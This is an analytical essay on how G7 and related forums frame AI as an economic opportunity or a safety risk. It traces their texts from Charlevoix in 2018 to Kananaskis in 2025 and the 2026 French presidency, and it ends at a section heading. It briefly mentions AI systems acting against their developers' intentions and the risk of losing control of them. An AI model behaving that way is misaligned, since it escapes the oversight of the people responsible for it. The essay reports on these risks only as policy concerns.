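# How the G7 and Similar Forums Frame Artificial Intelligence: Economic Opportunity and Safety

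## What the G7 and similar forums are, and what their statements do

The Group of Seven (G7) is an informal forum in which the leaders of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, together with the European Union, meet every year and publish what they have agreed. They issued their first statement on artificial intelligence (AI), the *Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), when Canada hosted the summit at Charlevoix, Quebec. It promoted AI but also safeguards, including privacy law, safety research and guidance on when a person should intervene in a machine's decision. When Canada hosted again, at Kananaskis, Alberta, the leaders issued the *G7 Leaders' Statement on AI for Prosperity* (2025), most of which concerns getting governments and small firms to use AI.

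John Kirton founded the University of Toronto's G7 Research Group, which tracks the summits. Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, describes a deliberate shift of emphasis from AI's risks to its rewards. The contrast may be less clear. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, also sees a turn away from risk in 2025. Both read the Charlevoix text, which makes twelve numbered promises, but Kraus groups it with early documents that generally emphasized benefits.

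### How the G7 works

The G7 has no treaty, no permanent secretariat and, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2026), no legal existence. Six countries held the first summit in 1975 at Rambouillet, near Paris, after the oil crisis. Canada joined a year later. The EU has taken part since 1977 but never holds the presidency. Russia belonged from 1998 until 2014, when the other members suspended it for annexing Crimea.

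The presidency passes each year from one member to the next. Global Affairs Canada's *Canada and the G7* gives the order as France, the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, Italy and Canada. France holds it in 2026 and the United States in 2027. The presiding country sets the year's priorities, hosts the leaders, organises the ministers' meetings and decides which outsiders to invite. Because the G7 has no standing staff, the presiding country also drafts the texts.

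Members decide by consensus, so a government can hold out against a sentence it dislikes, and a presidency that wants the sentence must find wording the others will accept. The resulting commitments are not legally binding, and no court enforces them. Such promises are usually called "soft law", a term Natorski (2025) applies in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* to the AI commitments that states negotiate in these forums. The G7 Research Group provides a partial substitute for enforcement by counting each separate promise as a commitment and scoring members on how far they carried it out.

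The leaders can also weaken a promise through their choice of words. They "commit" in the main part of the 2025 statement but more often "intend" or "plan" in its annex on small firms, and one pledge about funding AI for development covers only "interested G7 members".

Leaders write little of this themselves. Each has a sherpa, an official named after the Himalayan mountain guides, who negotiates summit texts on the leader's behalf. In France the job traditionally goes to the president's diplomatic adviser, according to the French Foreign Ministry. According to the Global Summitry Project's *G7 Overview*, sherpas do most of the negotiating, with help from deputies for foreign affairs and finance and from senior diplomats called political directors. In *The value of the G7* (2019), Peter Boehm, Canada's sherpa at Charlevoix, describes a "highly complex apparatus" behind the informality.

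Much of that apparatus consists of ministerial tracks, in which ministers with the same portfolio meet and their officials prepare texts. France organised its 2026 presidency into seven tracks (foreign affairs, development, trade, finance, digital, environment and home affairs), with almost 60 working groups. Outside groups representing business, labour, science and civil society send recommendations.

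Digital ministers mainly handle AI, but other officials are also involved. In 2025 the leaders asked for a work plan on AI and energy. In the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), they turned to finance ministers and central bank governors because of the rapid advance of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The choice of officials affects what the work emphasises. Energy ministers will tend to focus on how much electricity data centres need, and central bankers on a possible threat to financial stability.

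### From a list of priorities to a published text

The 2025 AI statement shows the usual sequence. On 7 June the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), Mark Carney, announced three "core missions" for the summit. The mission on energy security and the digital transition included AI, with the stated aim of "using artificial intelligence and quantum [technology] to unleash economic growth". So the presidency had tied AI to growth ten days before the leaders published anything on the subject.

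Carney also chose the format. Smith and Snyder (2025), in *Trump-less G7 summit produces consensus on AI, quantum and critical minerals*, report that he asked for a series of short joint statements on specific outcomes. A dispute about Russia's war in Ukraine could have blocked a single long communiqué. Negotiators settled many of the details before the summit opened.

By Monday 16 June a draft had reached the press. POLITICO's *G7 skirts touchy AI safety discussion* (2025) quoted the draft's central sentence, about driving "innovation and adoption", and the same sentence appears in the text the leaders issued on Tuesday. President Donald Trump flew home on Monday night, but his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, stayed, and the United States endorsed the statement.

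Publication of the statement led to further work by ministers. The leaders had told "relevant Ministers" to deliver the plan on AI and energy before the end of the year, and energy and environment ministers produced one in Toronto at the end of October. Industry, digital and technology ministers met in Montréal in December. In their declaration, the G7 ministers (2025) said they had held workshops on AI in government and were still developing a shared catalogue of AI tools and a roadmap for wider use.

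Leaders can also build on their ministers' work. In 2018 the innovation ministers adopted an AI statement in Montréal on 28 March. Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reaffirmed it just before the Charlevoix summit in June, where the leaders drew on the ministers' statement. The annex to the 2025 statement also builds on a report about AI in small firms from Italy's 2024 presidency.

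### Who stands behind a document

A leaders' statement is a text that all the leaders have agreed to. For decades the main statement was a long communiqué covering the whole agenda, sometimes issued with separate texts. The Charlevoix common vision, for example, was one of eight declarations that the leaders issued on the same day. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the G7 Do?* records that neither the 2025 nor the 2026 summit produced a joint final communiqué. Short statements on single subjects replaced it.

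G7 documents have varied titles, which don't reliably indicate a text's standing. Among the documents from Kananaskis, the G7 Research Group lists an action plan, a charter, a common vision and several statements. Non-member guests can sometimes add their support, as Egypt, Kenya and South Korea did for the G7 growth statement of 2026.

A ministerial declaration is agreed by the ministers in one track and usually covers a narrower subject in more detail. Not every ministers' meeting produces one. According to the G7 Research Group, in late 2025 the interior ministers issued a communiqué, the foreign ministers issued a joint statement, and the energy and environment ministers released a chairs' summary with eight other documents.

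A chair's summary is the presidency's account of what the participants discussed, and the host can include items of its own. The G7's *Chairs' Summary* (2018) of the ministers' meeting in Montréal, for instance, includes a Canadian announcement of up to 500 student work placements in AI. In a chair's statement, the presidency sets out a position on its own authority, and the other members need not endorse it line by line. According to Boehm's account, reported by Global News (2019), Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, kept a closing statement in his "back pocket" at Charlevoix in 2018 in case Trump blocked the joint communiqué.

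In practice, people mix these labels. Reuters' *G7 leaders sign joint statements on critical minerals, AI* (2025) said Carney would issue a chair's statement, but he published a chair's summary. The summary's authority is also debatable. Kirton (2025), in *The Significant Performance of the G7's 2025 Kananaskis Summit*, counts it as text that every member, including the United States, agreed to. Yet the summary has a passage on Ukraine, and Carney's office told Smith and Snyder that there was no joint statement on Ukraine because no wording could have satisfied all the partners. These accounts can both be true only if some governments allowed the chair's wording without adopting it as their own.

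A warning about AI in a chair's statement is evidence of the host's view, whereas the same warning in a leaders' statement is evidence that the United States, Japan and the European Union could all accept it.

### Other forums that issue texts on AI

The Group of Twenty (G20) consists of nineteen large economies, including China, India and Russia, plus the EU and the African Union. Its leaders normally issue a joint declaration. In 2024 they promised to work together to unlock AI's potential, share its benefits and reduce its risks, according to the Council of the EU's *International summits addressing artificial intelligence*.

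The AI summits began in Britain in 2023 and then moved to Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The host invites governments, companies and researchers, and each government decides whether to sign the closing declaration. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign in Paris in February 2025, and the declaration was issued with the other governments' signatures. In the G7, such a refusal would have blocked a joint statement or forced a rewrite.

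BRICS takes its name from Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, and has since admitted Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran, the United Arab Emirates and Indonesia. Its leaders also issue joint declarations.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, is based on a treaty and has a permanent staff, unlike the G7. Its members adopt formal recommendations, including one on AI in 2019, and the G7 passes much of its technical work to OECD staff.

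The United Nations General Assembly passes resolutions, which carry political weight but do not bind members as a treaty would. Kraus notes that all 193 member states, including China, supported the first major resolution on AI, which the United States introduced.

### Framing

Natorski examined agreed texts from the UN, the OECD, the G7 and other bodies and found that they routinely present opportunities and risks together. Even at the 2023 British summit, which had safety in its name, governments wrote of both "enormous global opportunities" and "serious, even catastrophic, harm" in the same declaration. Since mentioning both is so common, it is more informative to compare which one a text makes more prominent and which one leads to a promise.

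The communication scholar Robert Entman gave a widely used definition of framing. To frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them ..." (Entman, 1993, *Framing*), that is, more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. The selection promotes a view of what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge it and what would remedy it. In Entman's example, American reporters during the Cold War treated a foreign civil war as the problem and communist rebels as its cause, condemned the rebels for atheistic aggression, and presented American support for the other side as the remedy. A single sentence may serve several of these four functions, though many sentences serve none.

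Entman's evidence that framing can change decisions comes from an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They described a disease that would kill 600 people and asked participants to choose between a programme with a certain result and a gamble. The certain result was always the same, but 72 per cent chose it when it was described as "200 people will be saved" and only 22 per cent when it was described as "400 people will die".

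The sentence that POLITICO saw in draft can be used to test the four parts. In it, the G7 leaders say that "we must better drive innovation and adoption of secure, responsible, and trustworthy AI". They add that this AI should benefit people, mitigate "negative externalities" and promote national security.

- **Problem:** the world has yet to realise AI's potential to bring prosperity, which the leaders describe in the sentence just before.
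- **Cause:** governments have not done enough to encourage innovation and use. The leaders only imply this, through the word "better".
- **Judgement:** AI is good provided that it has the listed qualities. Harm enters as an "externality", the economist's term for a cost that falls on people outside a transaction.
- **Remedy:** more innovation and more adoption.

A Charlevoix promise to "provide guidance on human intervention in AI decision-making processes" has a quite different frame. The implied problem is a machine deciding without a proper human check, and the remedy is guidance. But in the next item, the leaders promise to promote companies' use of AI. A text that seven governments have negotiated can easily contain more than one frame, and Entman's remark that a frame in political news is "the imprint of power" applies well to such bargaining.

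In this analysis, what a statement leaves out matters as much as what it includes. Kraus points out that the 2025 statement does not mention AI-powered biological threats or deepfake fraud (deception with realistic fake recordings or images). Repetition also matters, and Tech Policy Press' *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* notes the frequent use of "growth", "prosperity" and "competitiveness". Entman cautions that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced its readers.

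### Safety, security, trustworthiness and adoption

Four words recur in these documents, usually without definitions.

*AI safety* means preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because a system acts against its developers' intentions. The word "safety" occurs three times in the Charlevoix text, once with data quality, once with liability and bias, and once with transparency. It does not occur in the 2025 statement, as Kraus observes. "Safe" appears there only in the title of a 2024 action plan.

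*AI security* means protecting AI systems from attack and protecting others from attacks made with AI. At Charlevoix the leaders wrote about cybersecurity, data security and digital security, which are all close to that meaning. In the 2025 statement they described AI as "secure", but they used "security" only for the nation, energy supply and jobs. Some governments also use "security" for much of what others call safety. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025 and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kraus concedes that one could see the new name as largely a rebranding, though dropping bias did change the institute's scope.

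*Trustworthiness* has the loosest meaning of the four. In 2023 the G7 leaders made "trustworthy AI" a common goal in line with democratic values, which treats trustworthiness as a quality of the system. In the 2025 annex, trust is mostly something customers feel, and it appears under a heading about unlocking opportunity. The leaders even presented the Hiroshima AI Process, their work since 2023 on principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, as a way to give small firms' customers confidence.

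*AI adoption* is the use of AI by businesses, public bodies and individuals. The word "adoption" occurs three times in the Charlevoix text, as often as "safety", and more than twenty times in the 2025 statement and its annex.

The stock phrase that combines these ideas has also changed. The 2024 action plan used "safe, secure and trustworthy AI". A year later the leaders wrote "secure, responsible, and trustworthy AI", and the digital ministers kept the newer wording when they met in Paris in 2026, according to CADE's *G7 ministers back AI openness, synthetic content detection, and child online safety*.

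## How the presidency sets the emphasis: from Charlevoix to Kananaskis

The host drafts the G7's texts, so each year's language on AI usually reflects what that country wanted. In 2016 and 2019, however, the other members accepted less than the host had asked for.

| Presidency | What the host wanted on AI | What the leaders agreed on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Japan 2016 | Shared principles for developers, including human control | Nothing; ministers backed AI research |
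| Italy 2017 | An inclusive "Next Production Revolution" | Nothing; ministers endorsed "human-centric" AI |
| Canada 2018 | Growth, trust and inclusion together | The Charlevoix Common Vision |
| France 2019 | Less inequality, and an international expert panel | Two paragraphs, with a nod to the panel's successor |
| United States 2020 | Joint research, growth and a counterweight to China | Nothing |
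| United Kingdom 2021 | AI was a minor subject | One promise, on a "human centric" approach |
| Germany 2022 | AI was a minor subject | Support for existing work |
| Japan 2023 | A joint response to generative AI | The Hiroshima AI Process |
| Italy 2024 | AI at work, in small firms and in government | Benefits and risks side by side |
| Canada 2025 | AI "to unleash economic growth" | The Statement on AI for Prosperity |

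### Japan and Italy start with ministers

In April 2016 Japan hosted the G7's information and communications technology (ICT) ministers at Takamatsu, their first meeting in 20 years. Sanae Takaichi, Japan's communications minister, presented eight principles for developing AI, including keeping AI networks under human control and respecting human dignity and privacy (The Japan Times, 2016). According to conference slides by Tsuchiya (2018), she wanted the G7 to lead a discussion of research guidelines as a "non-regulatory and non-binding international framework".

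Tsuchiya adds that the other countries agreed to this, but the official record is less definite. *Results of G-7 Ministerial Conference on Information and Communications Technology* (2016), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists most points as things the ministers "agreed", but AI only as something Japan "proposed". The declaration by the G7 (2016) ministers contains none of the eight principles from Japan's proposal, which was about control. It mentions AI once, between 5G and robotics, under a heading about fostering innovation. The ministers promised to encourage research on all these technologies and to take account of their "broader societal and economic implications". By Kirton's count, the leaders made no promises on AI when they met at Ise-Shima the next month.

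Italy approached the subject through manufacturing. Its theme for the ICT and industry ministers in September 2017 was the "Next Production Revolution", meaning the changes that digital and other technologies were already bringing to production (G7, 2017). In an annex on "human-centric" AI, the ministers began with "immense benefits to our economies and societies", then cited efficiency, lower costs and faster decisions (G7, 2017). They did not define "human-centric", but they connected it with developing AI in harmony with "our laws, our policies and our values". They listed growth, jobs, productivity and innovation before noting discussions about accountability, transparency, privacy and safety. They promised only further study and dialogue. The leaders had made no AI commitments when they met at Taormina that May.

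### Charlevoix: growth and safeguards in one text

Canada's 2018 presidency presented safeguards partly as a means to growth. In Montréal in March 2018, the G7 innovation ministers set out three connected aims: economic growth from AI, trust in AI and its adoption, and inclusivity (G7, 2018). They called trust and adoption "necessary ingredients for economic growth" and cited an estimate that AI could generate trillions of dollars a year by 2030. The reasoning is that AI adds to growth only if people use it, and people will not use what they do not trust. The ministers therefore listed safe products, respect for privacy, accountability and the prevention of misuse as ways of encouraging trust and adoption.

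The leaders kept that design at Charlevoix in June. Privacy gets the most space of all the safeguards in their twelve numbered promises. They promised to develop "appropriate legal regimes", enforce existing privacy law and tell people how AI systems may use their data. A later item commits them to AI design that respects data protection rules. The Facebook data scandal may have contributed to this emphasis. According to *G7 nations agree on a 'common vision' for AI* (2018), a news report on the Montréal meeting, the Canadian minister Jean-Yves Duclos noted concerns "around the G7 table" about the abuse of Facebook users' personal data. But ministers had been promising to protect privacy since 2016, so the scandal can explain at most part of the emphasis.

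The leaders gave safety research a single clause, in which they said they would promote "research and development by industry in safety, assurance, data quality, and data security". Assurance means evidence that a system works as its maker claims. The leaders left this research to companies and named no particular danger for it to address. They went a little further than their ministers on human intervention. The ministers had endorsed initiatives on guidance, "notably those led by industry". The leaders dropped the reference to industry and promised to "provide guidance" themselves, but didn't say who would write it or which decisions it would cover.

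Six of the twelve items mention women or gender. The leaders promised to involve women, underrepresented populations and marginalized individuals at every stage of building AI, to counter harmful stereotypes, and to invest in AI that would help unpaid caregivers, most of whom are women. This matches the host's other work at the summit, where Canada rallied nearly $3.8 billion for educating women and girls in crises and conflicts, according to Darpan Magazine. The promises on work, which overlap with those on gender, cover apprenticeships, lifelong learning, retraining and "active labour market policies", meaning public programmes that help people find or prepare for jobs.

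The same list also promotes business use of AI. The first item opens with "human-centric AI and commercial adoption of AI", before any safeguard. Another encourages companies to invest in AI for economic growth "while addressing" bias, liability, safety and misuse. The leaders also promised to promote AI in small firms and in companies outside the technology sector, a goal that became the main subject at Kananaskis seven years later.

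The last item, on trade, also favours business. The leaders opposed forced technology transfer, unjustified rules that data must stay inside a country, and demands that companies disclose source code. When the ministers made the same point about source code in 2016 and March 2018, they also mentioned governments' "legitimate interest" in assessing whether such products are secure. The leaders left out that qualification, which might well have helped a regulator who wanted to inspect an AI system.

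Charlevoix is therefore cautious only about bias, breaches of privacy, unemployment and exclusion. It does not mention catastrophic misuse or people losing control of an AI system. It also contains no named programme, budget or deadline.

### France, the United States and the Global Partnership on AI

France chose "Fight Against Inequalities" as the theme for its 2019 summit at Biarritz (International Institute for Sustainable Development [IISD], 2019). The digital ministers applied the theme to AI when they met in Paris in May. In the G7's *Chair's Summary* of that meeting, France warned that AI might perpetuate or increase inequality because some people would lack access to it and developers could build bias into it.

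France had also proposed, with Canada, an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments. Justin Trudeau said the panel would help with "addressing some of the ethical concerns we will face in this area", according to a WIRED article that the Social Science Research Council excerpted. By the May meeting, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, the European Union, India and New Zealand had expressed interest, but France's list of interested parties does not include the United States.

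The French presidency planned to keep discussing the panel among the sherpas until the summit. By August it had a softer name, the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), and in the G7's *Biarritz Strategy for an Open, Free and Secure Digital Transformation* (2019), the leaders only "acknowledge" it as "an initiative proposed by Canada and France". Their only counted AI promise that year was to keep exploring ways to share research and bring initiatives together. They wrote that AI could open "an unprecedented cycle of innovation and growth". They also echoed the French warning about inequality in weaker form, writing that AI might have "disparate effects" on the economy and privacy, and implications for democracy.

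The Next Web's *US joins G7 AI alliance to counter China's influence* (2020) reports that American officials had feared the partnership would hurt American technology companies, even though it could not regulate them or make binding recommendations. It adds that Cédric O, the French digital affairs minister, warned Washington that staying out would help China. This argument seems to have worked, as the United States joined in May 2020, during its own G7 presidency. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, told the Associated Press that democracies needed shared principles to counter China's record of "twisting technology" in ways that threaten civil liberties, according to Daily Excelsior's *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China*. The technology ministers launched the partnership after a virtual meeting on 28 May, according to Global Government Forum's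 *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020).

Fourteen countries and the EU published the founding statement of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (2020) on 15 June. The partnership would have expert groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. The OECD would host its secretariat in Paris, with centres of expertise there and in Montréal. The founders described AI development "grounded in human rights, inclusion, diversity, innovation, and economic growth". Canada and France had used almost the same words in their joint statement just before Charlevoix, and the leaders had repeated them at Biarritz. But the two hosts had proposed a body to assess AI as the climate panel assesses climate science, and the new partnership was for research and applied projects. The change of name came at least nine months before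 the United States joined. It may have been a concession to Washington, though the timing alone can't show that.

The pandemic prevented an in-person summit in 2020, and the leaders made no AI commitments that year. Kratsios made the American host's aims clear enough when he said, according to FedScoop, that the G7's technology cooperation would bring "accelerated scientific discovery and strong economic growth".

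### From Cornwall to Apulia

AI then almost disappeared from the leaders' texts. At Cornwall in 2021, under the British presidency, the leaders made one promise on AI, to rally partners around an "open and human centric approach" ahead of a Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) meeting in Paris. Kirton counts no AI promises at Elmau, Germany, in 2022. Kraus finds support for the partnership at both summits but notes that AI was not central to either. Cornwall took place during the pandemic, and Elmau four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

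In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content on request. Six months later, at Hiroshima, the G7 leaders recognised a need to "immediately take stock of the opportunities and challenges" of generative AI and told their ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI Process. Japan was returning to something like Takaichi's 2016 idea of voluntary principles for the people who build AI. The other ministers had left those principles out of their declaration in 2016, but in 2023 they helped to write a code of conduct. Japan was the host both times and took the same general approach, so ChatGPT is the most likely reason the other ministers responded differently.

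Italy's presidency in 2024 gave roughly equal room to benefits and risks. The leaders at Apulia promised to "harness the benefits and manage the risks" of AI. They would take a "risk-based approach", in which the strictness of the rules depends on the danger, while seeking innovation and growth. Kirton's list of their AI commitments shows how wide the agenda had become:

- On work, the leaders asked labour ministers for an action plan to use AI for "decent work and workers' rights", with retraining and attention to risks in the labour market. They also wanted dialogue with workers' organisations.
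- On safety, they promised closer coordination between their "institutes and offices focused on AI", so as to reach a shared understanding of risk management and advance international standards.
- On business, they promised to help small firms adopt and develop AI, and encouraged competition authorities to watch the AI industry for problems.

The promise about institutes comes closer than anything else in these texts to later ideas of AI safety. The United Kingdom and the United States had founded public bodies in 2023 to study and test advanced AI, and other countries, including Japan and Canada, founded or planned their own. Canada launched its institute in November 2024, according to the Lethbridge Herald's *Trudeau says powering AI without compromising climate change is a G7 priority* (2025). By promising coordination, the leaders gave these bodies a place in the G7's work.

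Pope Francis, whom Italy had invited to speak, gave the summit's starkest warning when he called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and kill people without a human decision. None of the AI commitments that Kirton lists from Apulia includes such a ban. By inviting a guest, a presidency can put a warning before the leaders and the press without asking the other members to endorse it.

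Italy's ministers also worked extensively on adoption. In March, according to the UK government, they agreed on a toolkit to help public bodies turn principles of "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" into policies, and to look for ways to monitor the Hiroshima code. When they met again at Cernobbio later in the year, they presented the toolkit as a means to "safe and reliable use" of AI in government, Agence Europe reported. Italy also produced the report on AI in small firms that Canada would cite. Two of the main subjects at Kananaskis, government use and small firms, were therefore already on the G7's agenda before Canada took over. Canada kept both but dropped the coordination between institutes.

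### Kananaskis: adopting, powering and sharing AI

The office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) summed up the summit's work on AI as "Adopting, powering, and sharing" in its closing announcement. That is a fair summary of the G7 leaders' statement of June 2025, which Global News' *G7 leaders agree on AI adoption, critical minerals, but not Ukraine* (2025) described as the most detailed the leaders had produced on AI.

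The leaders' plans for adopting AI start with government. They promised to speed up its use in public services to improve quality and efficiency. Canada launched a "GovAI Grand Challenge", with a series of "Rapid Solution Labs" to find ways around barriers to using AI in public bodies. A new G7 AI Network of government experts would support the challenge, draw up a plan for expanding successful projects and compile a catalogue of tools that members could share. Ministers would also explore investment in infrastructure and in large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

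Small firms get both a section and an annex, the AI Adoption Roadmap, whose stated goal is to move them from "AI-aware" to "AI-powered". The leaders promised continued funding for adoption programmes, including access to computing power, and a "blueprint" with policy options and case studies, which the OECD would help prepare. They also planned exchanges to bring AI specialists into firms, and a toolkit for businesses that use AI. In December the ministers agreed a statement on the blueprint at a meeting whose first listed topic was "AI for growth", according to the UK government's *G7 Ministerial Declaration* (2025).

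The leaders accepted that wider use of AI would put "growing pressure on our energy grids" and affect how affordable and secure energy is. They proposed making models and data centres more efficient and using AI to run energy systems better. They also promised to help developing countries close gaps in infrastructure and skills, invest in locally led projects there and work with local universities, mostly through existing programmes. Sharing knowledge with those universities would be voluntary and "on mutually agreed terms".

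The statement discusses risk most fully in relation to energy. Elsewhere, risk appears mostly as a condition attached to a promise of adoption. Governments will use more AI "while respecting human rights and privacy", and small firms will adopt AI that respects personal data and intellectual property. The leaders mention "challenges for our labour markets" and a threat to job security in the creative industries. Their remedies are training and a "voluntary compendium of best practices", and Global News pointed out that they offered no plan for preventing large-scale job losses. The leaders also write of "disruption and exclusion from today's technological revolution", partly out of fear that poorer countries will have too little AI.

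Several of the Charlevoix promises have no counterpart in the 2025 Kananaskis statement. At Charlevoix the leaders promised to develop and enforce privacy law, but in 2025 they spoke only of respecting privacy while adopting AI. They also dropped safety research and the guidance on human intervention, and did not address dangers that had become prominent since 2018. In their Tech Policy Press critique, RAND Europe analysts Shamir and Khullar list the theft of advanced models, help with making chemical or biological weapons, and loss of control. They argue that the G7 was well placed to act on all of these because its members include the leading developers and countries used to cooperating on security.

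### Why Canada's two texts differ

Donald Trump was president in both years, and the United States accepted both texts. A different American president therefore can't explain the change in emphasis, although a change in Trump's policy might. The best-documented cause is a change within the Canadian government.

Four weeks before the 2025 Kananaskis summit, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney sent ministers a letter about the new government's priorities. Carney wrote that "longstanding weak productivity" was straining public finances and making life less affordable. As part of the remedy, he wrote that "Government itself must become much more productive by deploying AI at scale". The letter mentions no dangers from AI, and it reads much like the public-sector part of the Kananaskis statement.

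Evan Solomon, Canada's first minister for AI, was more explicit. In his first speech, on 10 June, a week before the leaders published their statement, he promised to move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation", according to Global News' *AI minister says focus is more on economic benefits, less on regulation* (2025). *Canada's new AI minister says he won't 'over-index' on AI regulation* (Shankar, 2025) quotes him as saying that Canada's fight was "not to scare people". He still saw a role for regulation, which he said should make sure that "the horse doesn't kick people in the face" and would begin with data and privacy. His four priorities were a larger Canadian AI industry, more adoption, public trust, and Canadian sovereignty over the technology. Adoption and trust both appear in the G7 statement.

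BetaKit's *AI minister Evan Solomon wary of overdoing regulation* contrasts this with Trudeau, who had called for guardrails, signed the first binding international treaty on AI and proposed Canada's first AI law, which never passed. But the 2025 statement's attention to electricity predates Carney. The Lethbridge Herald reported that in February Trudeau, then still prime minister, told a meeting in Paris that electricity for AI would be a key G7 priority, but said that supplying it must not hinder the fight against climate change. The leaders' AI statement addresses electricity but does not contain the word "climate".

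That omission helps in judging the second candidate, American policy. Canada did write about climate in the G7's *Chair's Summary* (2025), which notes a discussion of energy "while mitigating the impact on climate and the environment". The pattern recurred when energy and environment ministers met that autumn. Kirton counted eight references to climate change, seven in the chairs' summary and one in a text that all the members had negotiated. Canada seems to have used its own documents to say what the group would not. The Trump administration is the most likely objector, though neither document names one.

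AI safety shows no such pattern. In the same chair's summary, Canada condensed the AI statement to "secure, responsible and trustworthy AI adoption", powering AI and closing digital divides. It added no warning. The closing announcement from Carney's office offered up to $185.6 million for adopting and commercialising AI and also mentioned no dangers. If Canada had wanted a stronger passage on safety and the United States had blocked it, the texts Canada wrote alone would probably show some trace of that. But Carney's government may have held back to avoid a quarrel with Trump. Kraus infers something similar about foreign leaders in general.

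The United States certainly opposed AI rules. Vice President JD Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris that February. Solomon said that the United States and China had "no desire to buy into any constraint or regulation" and that for Canada to regulate alone would be a "waste of time". Solomon's remarks are direct evidence that American policy affected Canadian thinking about domestic law, but weaker evidence about the G7 text, in which the United States accepted more than its rhetoric would suggest. The leaders supported raising awareness of the reporting system for the Hiroshima code and cited a United Nations agreement on digital policy. A month later, the White House criticised "vague 'codes of conduct'" in its AI Action Plan.

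American resistance was not new. The first Trump administration stayed out of the Global Partnership for months and joined when officials came to see it as useful against China. Kratsios, who explained that decision in 2020, later returned to government and told a United Nations debate in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", as Axios (2025) reported. Joining the partnership was compatible with that position because the partnership had no power to control AI. The first administration was also willing to accept texts that combined growth and safeguards. The White House listed the Montréal ministers' statement and the Biarritz strategy among its international AI work, though not the leaders' vision from Charlevoix.

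The American attitude to some of the subjects that Charlevoix grouped with AI risk does seem to have changed. Kraus explains that many Republicans had come to regard "AI safety" as a cover for left-wing social policy, and that the AI Action Plan called for removing diversity, misinformation and climate change from official guidance on AI risk. The reduced attention to gender in the G7 texts fits this shift. Charlevoix included "women, underrepresented populations and marginalized individuals" as decision-makers in AI. In 2025 the only remaining promise was to encourage girls and "members of communities left behind by globalization" to study science, and to bring more women into AI work. American pressure plausibly explains that wording and the missing climate language, but it is a less convincing explanation for the missing safety research.

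Slow growth is also a documented motive, since Carney gave it as a reason for using AI. Solomon said adoption could raise Canada's gross domestic product by up to eight per cent and warned of a "terrible productivity loss" if rules held innovation back. The size of the gain is uncertain. BetaKit reported Solomon's figure alongside a study of 7,000 workplaces that found limited productivity gains from chatbots. Weak growth was also not new. In 2018 the innovation ministers had already recommended AI to countries "struggling with an aging population", but with safeguards. Slow growth explains why a government would want adoption, but not why it would say less about harm. Carney's letter also cites a newer pressure, the upheaval in world trade, which made economic strength more urgent for a country so dependent on the American market.

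The effect of generative AI is harder to determine, because it arrived before both a turn towards risk in 2023 and a turn towards growth in 2025. Kraus describes how the first could lead to the second. ChatGPT alarmed people, but it also set off a race for investment, and governments with promising companies of their own began to worry about falling behind. France is the clearest case. It had proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, then opposed such rules in late 2023, after the French company Mistral had raised 105 million euros. Cédric O, who had pressed Washington to join the Global Partnership, was by then a co-founder of Mistral and warned that the Act "could kill" the company. Since all this happened before Trump's re-election, Kraus concludes that American policy can't account for the whole shift. Shamir and Khullar suggest that the speed of technical progress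 may have pushed countries to compete.

In Canada's case, the arrival of generative AI probably explains what the 2025 promises contained better than it explains their lack of caution. In 2018, a government could hardly have planned to invest in large language models for its own departments. By 2025, such products were on the market, and some small firms had not yet adopted them.

By 2025, there were also other venues for safety work. AI safety institutes, the Hiroshima code and the AI summits had all been created since 2018. Just before Kananaskis, Carney and the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced a separate agreement on AI, which included a partnership between the two countries' institutes, according to Tech Policy Press. So Canada was still cooperating on safety while it hosted a summit that barely mentioned the subject. Officials may have thought the G7 statement did not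 need to cover safety, though they did not give this reason in the summit documents.

Canada's language has since moved some way back toward that of Charlevoix. Promoting the national strategy *AI for All* in June 2026, Solomon spoke of "building trust" and "responsible and inclusive AI" (Government of Canada, *Minister Solomon highlights Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, 2026). He said the aim was to seize opportunities while "ensuring no one is left behind", which is close to the Charlevoix wording.

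## How negotiation between members changes the wording

The presidency drafts the text, but any other member can refuse to accept a sentence. The presidency can then soften the wording, make a duty voluntary, move the subject to a less prominent document, or drop it. All four happened to French proposals on AI and the environment in May 2026, after the United States objected.

Officials do most of the negotiating before the ministers arrive. According to the French government's press kit, *Présidence française du G7 filière numérique* (2026), the digital ministries held four two-day working meetings between February and May, and three more sessions online. The last working meeting ended two days before the ministers gathered in Paris. The ministers' agenda allowed ten minutes for adopting the declaration.

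During negotiations, officials put square brackets around words they have not yet agreed on or confirmed. A line-numbered copy of the G7 ministers' declaration of December 2025, on a Japanese ministry's website, still has brackets around the name of the guest country, South Korea. The G7 text that Canada published has no brackets.

### From "safe" to "secure"

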